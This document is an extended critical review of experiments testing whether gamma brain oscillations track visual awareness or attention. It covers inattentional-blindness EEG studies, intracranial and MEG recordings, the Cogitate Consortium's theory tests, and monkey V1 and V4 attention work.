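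Everyone saw examples of the rectangles beforehand so that they would notice them during the colour task. Two people still didn't notice them, so Pitts and colleagues excluded those two, which left 20. People can therefore overlook a shape hundreds of times even when they know it exists and it appears alone, where they are looking.

Average gamma, measured relative to the level just before the change, was 0.13 microvolts for rectangles and −0.02 for random arrangements when the rectangles were relevant. When the rectangles were irrelevant, it was 0.02 and −0.03. The difference between rectangles and random arrangements therefore fell from 0.15 to 0.05 microvolts, but it was significant in both cases. The effect of relevance was also significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.035).

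Pitts and colleagues nevertheless describe gamma as absent for irrelevant shapes, because in an additional test only the relevant rectangles produced a response significantly different from zero. This is weak evidence of absence, since a response that doesn't differ significantly from zero may still be there. Their main comparison in all three experiments was between shapes and random arrangements, and on that measure irrelevant rectangles produced about a third as much extra gamma as relevant ones.

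That remaining third could be gamma that goes with seeing, but it could equally come from spatial attention, or from the processing of any arrangement of lines with a visible outline. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone in the analysis was aware of the rectangles. In the middle phase of experiment 1, people also saw shapes they didn't need for the task, while attending mainly to the ring. Averaging the two groups in that phase gives a difference of 0.003 microvolts, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.04. If seeing alone added 0.05 microvolts, experiment 1 would probably have shown it. The extra gamma in experiment 2 may therefore come more from spatial attention than from awareness. This is only weak evidence, because the estimate of 0.05 is uncertain and the two experiments used different shapes and different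 people.

The colour patches also produced gamma only when people needed them for the task. This gamma came earlier, at 200–280 milliseconds, had a frequency of 60–80 Hz, and was strongest lower on the back and sides of the head. Pitts and colleagues present this as an exploratory result. If it holds up, relevance affects gamma at more than one frequency. The result also shows how easily a fixed window can miss a response, since a search at 30–40 Hz and 340–420 milliseconds would not have found this one.

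### Shapes that resemble the target

In the first two experiments, stimuli were either relevant to the task or irrelevant, and gamma and the P3 rose together. In the third experiment, 20 people saw vertical and horizontal rectangles and ellipses, mixed with random arrangements. Each person had one target at a time. When the target was the vertical ellipse, the horizontal ellipse resembled it most, followed by the vertical rectangle and then the horizontal rectangle.

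The P3 varied with this resemblance, averaging 10.5 microvolts for the target, 4.5 for the same shape in the other orientation, 3.1 for each of the two remaining shapes and 2.0 for random arrangements. Gamma did not vary with the resemblance. All four shapes produced more gamma than the random arrangements, and no two shapes differed significantly from each other.

So this gamma is not simply part of whatever produces the P3. However, the individual gamma responses were only just distinguishable from zero, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the target and the other shapes. It is good evidence that gamma doesn't vary with resemblance as steeply as the P3 does, but weaker evidence that gamma doesn't vary at all.

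### What this gamma followed

Taken together, the experiments contain four useful comparisons. The last column refers to gamma at 30–40 Hz.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the squares, then noticing them | Awareness, and probably some attention | The disc task | No measurable change |
| Noticing the squares, then needing them | Relevance and the place attended | Awareness, as far as the questionnaire could tell | Large rise |
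| Colour task against shape task | Relevance and the feature attended | Awareness and the place attended | Difference from random three times as large in the shape task |
| Shapes unlike the target against the target | Resemblance to the target | Awareness, place and type of object attended | No measurable change |

Spatial attention can't explain this pattern, because people attended to the same part of the screen in both tasks of experiment 2 and gamma still changed. It may still contribute to gamma, as the small response to irrelevant rectangles suggests.

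Attention to a feature or a type of object fits the results much better. In experiment 3, people were looking for one outline shape, and every outline shape produced gamma. In experiment 2, they were looking for red patches half the time, and outlines produced little gamma during those periods. Pitts and colleagues suggest that the response may depend on whether a stimulus is the same type of object as the target.

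This makes it difficult to say that gamma followed task relevance instead of attention. When the instructions made shapes relevant, people also began attending to shape. None of the experiments included a stimulus that had an attended feature but was irrelevant to the task, such as a square in a place where people knew no target would ever appear. If such a square produced gamma, feature attention would be the better explanation. Without that test, the results support step 1 of the argument (gamma follows attention) only if "attention" includes attention to features and objects, not just spatial attention.

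Pitts and colleagues prefer a working memory explanation, in which gamma reflects keeping task-relevant visual information in mind and the P3 reflects what people then do with it. The late timing fits this explanation. So does the contrast in experiment 3, since people may briefly hold every outline in mind before comparing it with the target.

But none of the three experiments varied how much people had to remember or for how long. People could reject a non-target shape at once and didn't have to recall it later. Those in the middle phase of experiment 1 must have remembered something about the squares, because they described them in the questionnaire afterwards, yet those squares produced no measurable gamma. If this gamma reflects memory, it must be short-term memory for the current task. An experiment could test this by asking people to hold one, two or three shapes in mind for several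 seconds and measuring whether gamma increases with the number of shapes and lasts through the delay.

The argument that this gamma is post-perceptual also has a gap. A post-perceptual process should disappear when people don't see the stimulus, even if the stimulus is relevant to the task. Pitts and his co-authors tested shapes that were unseen and irrelevant, seen and irrelevant, and seen and relevant, but none that were unseen and relevant. Gamma might have appeared for those too, in which case it would reflect attention that works with or without awareness. The patient GY's response near 40 Hz, which didn't depend on his awareness, makes this a real possibility. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the title's claim that this gamma isn't visual awareness than to its claim that it is post-perceptual.

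Even the negative half of the result applies only to the kind of gamma measured in these experiments, which was narrow in frequency, came late and was recorded at the scalp. Pitts and colleagues accept that other gamma responses might reflect processing that precedes awareness, or awareness itself, and they mention the two-band result of 2008 as a reason not to treat gamma as a single phenomenon. But their criticism of experiments in which the stimulus is always relevant to the task covers every frequency and recording method.

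Pitts and colleagues apply this objection to a 2003 experiment by Tallon-Baudry, which used a picture of a Dalmatian hidden among black and white blotches. The picture produced gamma only in people who could see the dog, but those people also had to say which way it was facing. Pitts and colleagues predict that the gamma would have vanished if people had seen the dog but it had been irrelevant to their task. The same objection applies to a 2012 study by Aru and colleagues, who linked gamma to processing before awareness but used only task-relevant stimuli.

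### Did the "unaware" people see nothing?

Experiment 1 relies on inattentional blindness, but there is good reason to doubt that people who deny noticing a stimulus always missed it completely. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker et al., 2025) reports five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the simplest one, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Of the 374 people analyzed, 107 said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. When the researchers told these 107 about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

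In other experiments, some people were shown no extra object but were still asked whether they had noticed one, which gave a measure of how willing people are to say yes. In the largest experiment, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds. 71% of the people who were shown the shape said they had noticed something, compared with only 7% of those who were not. People who are unsure seem to prefer answering "no", so some of those who deny noticing may have seen a little.

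The remaining sensitivity was usually small. In the largest experiment, the 2,339 people who denied noticing the moving shape were right about its colour 52.5% of the time and about its form 54.5%. They were no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

Reviewers for eLife thought the first version of the paper claimed too much. One of them recalculated the result of the red-line experiment. If 39 of the 107 people guessed wrong, about 39 others probably guessed right by chance, which leaves 29 who had some information. Moving those 29 to the group that noticed the line would lower the rate of inattentional blindness from 29% to 21%. On this view, the usual question exaggerates inattentional blindness, but most of it is real.

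The reviewers also objected to pooling everyone's single answers into one "super subject". The pooled result shows that the group had some information, but not which individuals had it. A correct guess doesn't necessarily indicate awareness either, as research on blindsight and masked stimuli shows. And some people may have seen the line without thinking it "unusual", since lines are common in psychology experiments.

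Nartker and colleagues answered some of these points. They dropped "unusual" from the question in the moving-shape experiments and still found some sensitivity. They also found that people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing were right about the line's location 56% of the time, though this is less impressive given that people one step less confident scored 49%. In the final version of the paper, they call residual awareness tentative and secondary to their main finding about sensitivity. eLife's editors rated the evidence "incomplete" in the first version and "convincing" in the final one.

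It is unclear how far this applies to the squares. The reviewers named the group's 2012 study, which supplied the data for experiment 1, as an example of better questioning. Besides answering a yes-or-no question, participants looked at example shapes, including some that had never appeared, and rated how confident they were of having seen each one. Nartker and colleagues reply that the study counted people as blind if their confidence was 3 or less on a five-point scale. Someone who is unsure whether they saw a square isn't necessarily blind to it, so it would be safer to say the 16 people had little or no awareness of the squares.

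The gamma result still holds after this correction, because it doesn't depend on anyone having been completely blind to the squares. The middle phase of experiment 1 is enough to show that people can see without this gamma, since they saw the squares then and the gamma was missing, whatever the 16 people had experienced before the questionnaire. Even if they had half-seen the squares at first, the squares became more noticeable afterwards and gamma still didn't rise.

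A better objection is that people in the middle phase may have seen the squares less clearly while watching the ring of discs than they did when looking for shapes. Nartker and colleagues think of awareness as a matter of degree. If they are right, and the squares did look less clear, then awareness changed between the disc task and the diamond task, and gamma might have followed that change. Experiment 2 makes this less likely, since the rectangles appeared alone for 300 milliseconds in an attended place. It doesn't rule it out, because an outline may look less vivid to someone who is counting red patches. Asking people to rate how clearly they saw each shape would settle this, but it would also make every shape relevant to the task.

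### Faces, a video game and the missing gamma analysis

Later experiments improved the design but mostly studied signals other than gamma. Shafto and Pitts (2015), in *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the three phases with line drawings of faces. This time the distracting task used green dots that moved in circles over the faces, so people attended to the area containing the faces throughout. Half of the 30 people in the analysis missed the faces at first. After the second phase, everyone was "very confident" of having seen them, and all but one estimated noticing them at least 50 times.

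The visual awareness negativity and an earlier response typical of faces were both absent while people were blind to the faces and present once they noticed them. The P3 appeared only when people had to look for faces with a missing feature. These results repeat half of the 2014 finding under better control of spatial attention. Shafto and Pitts did not test the gamma half, because they analysed only averaged responses and filtered out everything above 30 Hz.

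In all of these experiments, the questionnaire comes after hundreds of stimuli, so it can't show which ones a person saw. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that tests rival theories of consciousness, designed its second experiment to solve this problem. The conference abstract *Two stages of processing for visual awareness* (Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. People played an absorbing video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after the image appeared, and people said whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a computer program to tell seen from unseen trials by brain activity, then used it to label the other two-thirds, on which people were not asked.

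On the trials with a question, seen images produced the visual awareness negativity at about 220–270 milliseconds, then a pair of responses from about 320 to 550 milliseconds, one towards the front of the head and one at the back. The P3 appeared only at 800–1,000 milliseconds, 300 to 500 milliseconds after the question. On the trials without a question, both earlier stages still appeared but the P3 did not. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues conclude that awareness may need a second stage of processing after the visual awareness negativity. The P3 result agrees well with the 2014 experiments.

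If the program relied on the visual awareness negativity to label trials as "seen", then finding that response on those trials is partly circular. The images were also not truly irrelevant, since a question could follow any of them, which gave people a reason to monitor the background. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants.

It doesn't report any gamma analysis either. Pitts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists several conference presentations on the second experiment but no journal article with its results. The title of one presentation, a 2025 poster by Cui, Ekman and colleagues, includes "brain activity and synchronization" but no frequency range. Synchrony interests the consortium because one of the theories it tests predicts that synchrony should last as long as the experience does. The consortium's first experiment, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025)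 reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, didn't find sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex. According to the Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE*, the release of the second experiment's data is still in preparation.

A gamma analysis of those data would be useful because people sometimes missed images that they had reason to look out for. Those missed images are close to the unseen but relevant stimulus that the 2014 experiments lacked. If gamma rose for them too, it would be hard to call gamma post-perceptual, and the case for linking it to attention would be stronger.

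## Whether awareness has a gamma signature of its own

The 30–40 Hz gamma that depends on task relevance is only one of several gamma measurements. The best evidence that awareness has a gamma signature of its own comes from measurements of synchrony between distant parts of the brain, and from recordings with electrodes placed in or on the visual cortex.

### Synchrony when a word is visible

In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) flashed a Spanish word for 33 milliseconds between two geometric masks. The brightness of the masks determined whether people could see the word. About half a second later another word appeared, and the 15 participants pressed a button to indicate whether it matched the first. They were right on 94.5% of trials when the first word was visible and on 52.2% when it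 was invisible, which is no better than guessing.

People still processed the invisible words to some depth. In a separate test with the same masks, 20 people classified a visible word about 15 milliseconds faster if the invisible word before it belonged to the same category.

Melloni and colleagues measured synchrony with the phase-locking value. For a pair of electrodes, let Δₙ be the difference between the phases of the two signals on trial n. Over N trials,

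PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔₙ)|

Like coherence, this measure runs from 0 (the phase difference is random) to 1 (the phase difference is always the same), but it does not depend on amplitude as coherence does. The researchers averaged it over all 2,016 pairs of their 64 scalp electrodes.

Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, synchrony at 50–57 Hz was higher for visible words than for invisible ones (p = 0.044). Gamma power at those frequencies did not differ measurably (p = 0.448). Other differences came later, including a larger P3-like wave and a stronger slow rhythm over the front of the head while people held the word in memory. Melloni and colleagues propose that the early synchrony lets the word into awareness, but leave open whether the synchrony is the experience itself or only triggers it.

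Reporting is unlikely to explain the effect, because participants couldn't choose a button until the second word appeared, and 80–130 milliseconds is early for memory or decision processes. The timing is approximate, though, because the analysis used a 128-millisecond sliding window, which is longer than the effect.

Attention is harder to rule out. People attended to the same place at the same moment in both conditions, so deliberate spatial attention can't explain the difference. But a visible word may attract attention in a way that an invisible one doesn't, and every first word was relevant to the task. The visible words also gave people far more information, as their answers show, so the synchrony might depend on that information rather than on the experience of seeing the word. Melloni and colleagues reply that both kinds of word produced similar gamma power, which suggests to them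 that the brain processed both thoroughly. Their argument depends on scalp gamma power being a good measure of how thoroughly the brain processes a word.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers first searched for times and frequencies at which the conditions differed, then tested those same windows, and the result only just reached significance. They did check for the usual artefact, in which one source reaches two electrodes. This artefact would produce phase differences near zero and the most synchrony between neighbouring electrodes, and they found neither.

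Recordings from inside the brain give some support. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) showed masked words to ten patients with implanted electrodes. Words the patients did not consciously perceive produced gamma activity in several areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but no coherent activity over long distances. Local gamma can therefore occur without awareness, which makes long-range coordination the better candidate for a signature of awareness. *Rhythms of Consciousness*, a study of people who saw a different image with each eye, goes further, proposing that the contents of consciousness are whatever groups of neurons belong to a large gamma-synchronous ensemble at that moment.

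### A disc that vanishes and a picture that people recognise

In flash suppression, a clearly visible object disappears from awareness when other things suddenly appear around it. *Search for Information-Bearing Components in Neural Data* describes a version for monkeys. The monkey looks at a fixed point while a red disc is on the screen. After 1.4 seconds, a field of moving dots appears around the disc, and on some trials the disc seems to vanish although it is still there. The monkey releases a lever if this happens and otherwise keeps holding it, so researchers can compare two percepts of the same display.

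Wilke and colleagues (2006), in *Local field potential reflects perceptual suppression in monkey visual cortex*, recorded from V1 and two later visual areas, V2 and V4. They compared the response when the disc seemed to vanish with the response when the experimenters removed it. In the gamma range (30–50 Hz), the two responses were correlated in all three areas, and the change was considerably larger in V4 than in V1 or V2. This links gamma to what the monkey saw, but Wilke's team concluded that low-frequency power was more closely related to visibility than either gamma or spiking.

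Later work further weakens the case for linking gamma in V1 to awareness. Maier, Wilke and colleagues (2008), in *Divergence of fMRI and neural signals in V1 during perceptual suppression*, found in two monkeys that suppression reduced low-frequency power and the functional MRI signal but left spiking and high-frequency power unchanged. Even when V1 activity does change during suppression, the change may not involve awareness. Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, studied a related illusion in which an image flashed to one eye suppresses an image shown to the other. They found small changes in V1 in both anaesthetised and awake monkeys, so competition between the images seems to be enough to produce them.

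According to the talk abstract *Neural correlates of induced perceptual disappearance*, the discs were salient and the monkeys were attending to them, so inattention beforehand probably doesn't explain why the discs vanished. But once a disc has vanished, attention may move elsewhere, which could lower gamma in V4.

The monkeys also had to act on the disappearance, so the 2006 gamma result may partly reflect reporting. *Neural activity in the visual thalamus reflects perceptual suppression* (2009) showed that suppression reduced power at 9–30 Hz in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, when monkeys reported what they saw but not when they only watched. The firing of some thalamic neurons changed in both cases. The gamma result needs to be tested in the same way, with and without reports.

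Fisch and colleagues (2009) showed pictures to patients who had electrodes on the visual cortex, using masks to make the pictures hard to recognise. When a patient recognised a picture, gamma power rose sharply at sites that responded to particular categories of picture. The researchers compared this rise to ignition, and concluded that conscious perception arises locally, within the visual cortex.

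Fisch and colleagues analysed 30–70 Hz, but the signal was probably broadband high gamma rather than a rhythm. Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, point out that the effect began at about 50 Hz and continued up to the highest frequency analysed. In Aru and colleagues' own recordings from similar sites, it extended well beyond 70 Hz. If the signal was broadband high gamma, Fisch and colleagues' result means that neurons in later visual areas fire more when people recognise something. That fits research on monkeys. According to *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, 60–90% of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, change their activity with what the animal consciously perceives.

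Both attention and report could contribute to the ignition. Patients may recognise more pictures when they happen to be attending well, and they can hold a recognised picture in memory and report it. Comparing recognised with unrecognised pictures can't separate these processes from awareness. The same problem affects *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, which describes more high-frequency activity at the front of the brain when people were aware of a faint grating. Its design minimised the influence of preparing a movement, which is only one part of reporting.

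### Two ways to make a picture easier to see

Aru and colleagues had a different worry about Fisch's experiment. Gamma could be higher on seen trials because the visual cortex happened to process those pictures better, before people became aware of them. The same worry applies to faint gratings.

To test this, they showed six patients with epilepsy photographs of people partly hidden by visual noise, each for only 150 milliseconds. They made the pictures easier to see in two ways. Some had less noise than others, and the patients had studied half of the pictures beforehand without any noise. Less noise improves the information reaching the visual cortex, whereas prior exposure helps mainly through what the person already knows. A signal that reflects awareness itself should rise in both cases.

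Both methods made the patients report seeing a person more often, and the two gains were not significantly different. Experiments with 24 healthy people, and with eight who rated visibility on an 11-point scale, gave the same pattern. The researchers then examined the seven electrodes, in five patients, that responded more to pictures with a person than to pictures of background alone. These are the results for high gamma, at 70–150 Hz:

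| Comparison | Electrodes with a significant increase |
|---|---|
| Person seen rather than missed | 5 of 7 |
| Less noise rather than more | 6 of 7 |
| Studied beforehand rather than new | 0 of 7 |

The last row suggests that this gamma activity follows the sensory evidence in the picture rather than awareness. The first row agrees with Fisch and colleagues, and taken alone it would make the activity look like a correlate of awareness. Results at 30–70 Hz were similar but weaker.

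The experiment is clever, but its negative result is weaker than it looks. Prior exposure makes only some of the missed pictures visible. If gamma is higher by an amount g on seen trials, and prior exposure raises the share of seen trials by d, average gamma should rise by only d × g. For example, if seeing a picture adds 30% to gamma and prior exposure makes people see 20 percentage points more of the pictures, the expected rise is 6%. Aru and colleagues calculated that they had about a 90% chance of detecting a 30% rise, so they could easily have missed a 6% rise.

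Their positive result doesn't have this problem. Less noise increased the share of seen pictures by a similar amount, so any contribution from awareness should have been similarly small. Gamma rose clearly, so most of the rise must have come from the better picture. The experiment therefore shows that high gamma follows sensory evidence much more than awareness, but it doesn't rule out some contribution from awareness.

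Prior exposure may also have changed what people were willing to report. Someone who recognises the background of a studied picture can infer that there was a person in it. Patients rarely reported a person in pictures without one (1.5 times in 44, on average), but those pictures were always new, so this bias couldn't have affected those reports. The 11-point scale helps a little, but people can rate a picture as clearer because they know what is in it. If prior exposure changed only the reports, there would be no reason to expect gamma to rise.

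Aru and colleagues also considered whether repeating the pictures could have weakened the responses and so hidden an increase due to awareness. They think this unlikely because repeating a degraded picture usually strengthens the response.

### Faces at the threshold of visibility

Gavin Perry's *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence* (2016) makes the opposite comparison, in which the picture changes but the report stays the same. Perry used MEG with 25 people and mixed faces with noise that scrambles their structure but preserves the amount of coarse and fine detail. (Aru and colleagues' noise had also changed the level of detail, which might itself affect gamma.) Perry chose three noise levels for each person, so that faces should be almost impossible to detect at the first, detected half the time at the second and almost unmissable at the third. After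 each picture, people reported whether it had contained a face.

Perry excluded three people who saw too few of the threshold faces. Among the rest, 20 had an identifiable gamma source in the left hemisphere and 17 had one in the right. The table gives the 97.5% confidence intervals for the differences in gamma at 50–90 Hz, in percentage points relative to the level before the picture appeared.

| Comparison | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
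|---|---|---|
| Threshold faces: seen minus unseen | −1.6 to 1.3 | −1.4 to 3.1 |
| Seen faces: clear minus threshold | 1.0 to 4.1 | 0.6 to 4.9 |
| Unseen faces: threshold minus hidden | 1.2 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 2.8 |

Gamma rose with the clarity of the picture even when people reported seeing no face. It did not differ significantly between seen and unseen faces at the same noise level. In the left hemisphere, any effect of seeing the face was probably no more than about half the average effect of a clearer picture. In the right hemisphere, the interval is too wide to rule out an effect of seeing as large as that of a clearer picture. Perry acknowledges that the experiment could have missed a small effect of awareness.

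The two experiments support the same conclusion, but their results are in tension. At a fixed noise level, Aru and colleagues found more gamma for seen pictures, which they explained by chance variation in how well the cortex processed them. If that is right, Perry's experiment should also have shown a difference. Perhaps MEG was not sensitive enough to detect it, or perhaps the two experiments measured different things. Perry believes the MEG response was a rhythm, since it had a fairly narrow peak, whereas the response at the implanted electrodes was broadband.

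The increase for unseen faces is also not decisive, because many participants were more reluctant in the MEG session to report seeing faces and may have dimly seen some of those counted as unseen.

Perry suggests a way to reconcile these results with the positive ones. Most experiments that link gamma to awareness compare seeing something with seeing nothing. In Perry's experiment, and in Aru and colleagues', people always saw a picture, and only the meaningful structure in it came and went. Gamma might therefore be necessary for seeing anything at all but not determine whether people see a face. Perry also suggests that an area has to be active before it can contribute to seeing, and that gamma may simply accompany that activity. These data seem to me to support this reading only modestly.

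### Before perception or after it

Aru and colleagues and Pitts and colleagues both deny that gamma reflects the experience itself, but they give incompatible reasons. Aru's group thinks that gamma reflects processing that comes before awareness, while Pitts's group thinks that it reflects what people do with a stimulus once they have seen it.

The disagreement between Aru and colleagues and Pitts's team mostly disappears if they measured different signals. Aru and colleagues found gamma at electrodes on the visual cortex, mainly above 70 Hz, starting within the first few hundred milliseconds. Pitts's team found it at the scalp, at 30–40 Hz and about 400 milliseconds after the stimulus. The results also suggest that neither team's interpretation fits the other's signal. High gamma didn't increase when prior exposure made people see more pictures, as it should have if it depended on having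 seen them. The scalp gamma was missing when people saw shapes that were irrelevant to their task, which counts against it being necessary for seeing.

Neither inference is conclusive, because the test behind the first could have missed a small increase and the scalp recordings behind the second could have missed a weak response. Aru's experiment also leaves open whether high gamma in the visual cortex persists when a picture is irrelevant to the task, since every picture in it was relevant.

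### Gamma while people see something clearly

The Cogitate Consortium's first experiment provides an answer. Ferrante and colleagues showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, one at a time in the centre of the screen, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these people, 120 were in an MRI scanner, 102 had MEG recordings and 34 were patients with implanted electrodes. In some blocks people looked for a particular face and a particular object, which made letters irrelevant, and in others they looked for letters, which made faces and objects irrelevant. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures.

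The researchers trained a computer program to distinguish faces from objects using high gamma activity (70–150 Hz) from blocks in which both were irrelevant to the task, then tested it on blocks in which both were relevant. Using signals from the back of the brain, the program was more than 95% accurate for roughly as long as the picture was on the screen. Using signals from the prefrontal cortex, at the front, it reached about 70%, and only between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. So, unlike the scalp gamma in Pitts's experiments, high gamma in the visual cortex carries information about a picture whether or not people need it.

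Ferrante and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish high gamma as a signature of awareness. Participants saw every picture, so it can't show whether high gamma would carry the same information about unseen ones. The researchers aimed to test theories of consciousness, and chose high gamma because it follows neuronal spiking. They accept that some readers will think they tracked stimulus processing rather than consciousness.

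Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to lie mainly in the back of the cortex. They predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised with V1 and V2 in the gamma range for as long as a person saw a picture. Global neuronal workspace theory instead predicts a brief connection between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears.

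The team had committed in advance to a measure called pairwise phase consistency. With Δⱼ as the phase difference between two sites on trial j, it is the average of cos(Δⱼ − Δₖ) over all pairs of trials. It equals 1 if the phase difference never changes and averages 0 if it is random. It is related to the phase-locking value by

PPC = (N × PLV² − 1) / (N − 1)

The correction matters because the phase-locking value is biased upwards with few trials. For sites that prefer faces, the researchers then subtracted synchrony during objects from synchrony during faces, and did the reverse for sites that prefer objects.

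The recordings showed no sustained gamma synchrony. The implanted electrodes did show extra synchrony between the specialised sites and V1/V2, but only at 2–25 Hz and for less than 0.75 seconds, and the ordinary response to the picture appearing explained most of it. They showed no such synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the predicted window. MEG showed early, low-frequency synchrony between face areas and both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, again mostly explained by this response.

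An unplanned analysis, which measured whether the strength of activity at two sites rose and fell together regardless of phase, gave a different answer. In the implanted-electrode recordings, gamma strength in the prefrontal cortex varied with gamma strength at both face and object sites, in the time window that workspace theory predicts. The paper's abstract describes this as "content-specific synchronization between frontal and early visual areas", but the gamma link was with the specialised areas, and it was between amplitudes, which can vary together without a shared rhythm. Object sites also had a brief amplitude link with V1/V2, mostly in the gamma range.

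Defenders of integrated information theory reply that the test was weak. Only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, the areas that mattered for the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The final analysis also included sites that were not active the whole time the picture was shown, although the prediction concerned sites that were. Tiny eye movements may have shifted the image onto different V1 neurons after half a second, which would break up synchrony at any one electrode. Finally, the relevant synchrony may be at lower frequencies, where the experiment did find some.

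The point about electrodes is a good one. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, and 3 is a common minimum for taking the difference seriously. For the implanted electrodes, the factors in favour of no synchrony with V1/V2 ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, so some of these comparisons were close to uninformative. The factors for MEG were all above 3, but MEG gamma is weak. Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when they used only active electrodes, which partly answers the second objection. Appealing to lower frequencies may save the theory, but it means giving up the claim about gamma. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from visual cortex much more densely.

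The result doesn't contradict Melloni and colleagues. Subtracting the object condition from the face condition removes any synchrony that accompanies both, so this analysis would not detect a burst of gamma synchrony across the brain that came with every conscious percept.

### Different measures, different answers

| Measure | Evidence for a link with awareness | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
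| Gamma power outside the head | The mid-frequency MEG band for faint gratings | No clear difference for threshold faces (Perry); no scalp gamma for visible but irrelevant squares |
| Gamma power in monkey visual cortex | Falls in V4 when a disc seems to vanish | High-frequency power in V1 unchanged (Maier and colleagues) |
| Broadband high gamma | Higher for seen pictures | Rises with picture quality but not measurably with prior exposure (Aru and colleagues) |
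| Long-range gamma phase synchrony | Higher for visible words (Melloni and colleagues) | No sustained, content-specific synchrony during clear vision (Ferrante and colleagues) |

Broadband high gamma is the easiest to interpret because it reflects how strongly neurons respond to a picture, which affects whether people see it. The results of these experiments can be explained without a rhythm. Findings on power in narrower gamma bands are mixed. As Perry noticed, the positive findings mostly involve stimuli that people either saw or missed entirely. None of these findings rules out both attention and report as explanations.

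Long-range phase synchrony is the best remaining candidate for a signature of awareness, though largely because researchers have tested it less. None of these experiments measured it while using prior exposure to make pictures easier to see. Aru and colleagues wanted to, but their electrodes covered too little of the brain. The positive result comes from a study of 15 people (p = 0.044) in which the words were always relevant to the task.

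The evidence against a special link between gamma and awareness is strongest for gamma power and weakest for synchrony. This is a problem for the argument that gamma follows attention and not awareness, because the routing hypothesis in step 2 is about synchrony.

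## How attention changes gamma within a visual area

Step 1 of the argument requires both that gamma is weakly linked to awareness and that it rises when a person or animal attends to a stimulus. The most direct evidence on attention comes from electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys, and the result depends on the visual area recorded.

### Stronger gamma in V4

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to stimuli in only one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Researchers can therefore put one stimulus inside the receptive field of the neurons they are recording and another elsewhere, and train a monkey to attend to one or the other. The display stays the same, so any difference in the recordings should come from attention.

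Fries, Reynolds and colleagues (2001), in *Modulation of Oscillatory Neuronal Synchronization by Selective Visual Attention*, used this approach in the later visual area V4. They measured spike-field coherence, which is the coherence between neurons' spikes and the local field potential. It is high when neurons consistently fire at the same point in the rhythm. Attention to the stimulus in the receptive field raised this coherence at 35–90 Hz and lowered it below 17 Hz.

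*Spatial attention modulates visual gamma oscillations across the human ventral stream* (Magazzini and Singh, 2018) lists several later experiments on monkeys that support this finding. In these experiments, attention strengthened gamma in V4, whether the researchers measured power, spike-field coherence or synchrony between the spikes of different neurons.

*Gamma-band synchronization in visual cortex predicts speed of change detection* (Womelsdorf, Fries and colleagues, 2006) linked V4 gamma to behaviour. Monkeys had to respond to a change in one stimulus and ignore another. They reacted fastest when the relevant stimulus produced strong gamma synchrony, and slowest when the distractor did. General alertness can't easily explain this, because it should speed up reactions whichever stimulus had the stronger gamma. A better explanation is that the monkeys' attention sometimes drifted to the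 distractor and gamma shifted with it. If so, V4 gamma follows the animal's actual attention, even when that differs from the experimenter's instructions.

None of this shows that gamma does anything for attention. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* describes how gamma may rise simply because attention strengthens the input to an area. It would rise whether it helped pass signals on or held them back. Stronger input could also speed up the monkey's response, which would produce the correlation with reaction time even if gamma had no effect on it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know how the area's input and output change, as well as its gamma.

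### Weaker gamma in V1

Chalk, Herrero and colleagues (2010), in *Attention Reduces Stimulus-Driven Gamma Frequency Oscillations and Spike Field Coherence in V1*, found the opposite effect one step earlier in the visual system. They recorded from 258 sites in V1 of three monkeys. Two identical dark bars appeared, one on the receptive field and one in the opposite half of the visual field. A cue had told the monkey which bar to attend to. After at least half a second, a small bright patch appeared at the centre of one bar, and the monkey had to release a touch bar if the patch was on the cued bar.

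Attention made the V1 neurons fire more, as it usually does, but reduced gamma power at 30–50 Hz. The reduction was largest for long bars and high contrasts. Spike-field coherence also fell in the experiment that varied contrast (p = 0.03), but in the experiment that varied bar length, it fell only for the shorter bars. The results were less consistent in one of the three monkeys.

Extra spiking can't have produced this result, because both gamma measures fell while firing increased.

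The V1 and V4 experiments used different animals and tasks, which could explain why their results differ. Chalk and colleagues addressed this by recording from both areas at once in one of their monkeys, using small gratings that activated neurons in both. Attention reduced spike-field coherence in V1, mainly at 30–40 Hz, and increased it in V4, mainly at 55–70 Hz. Because the animal, stimulus and task were the same for both areas, the difference must lie in the areas themselves or in how the stimulus activated them. The main limitation is that this comparison comes from a single monkey.

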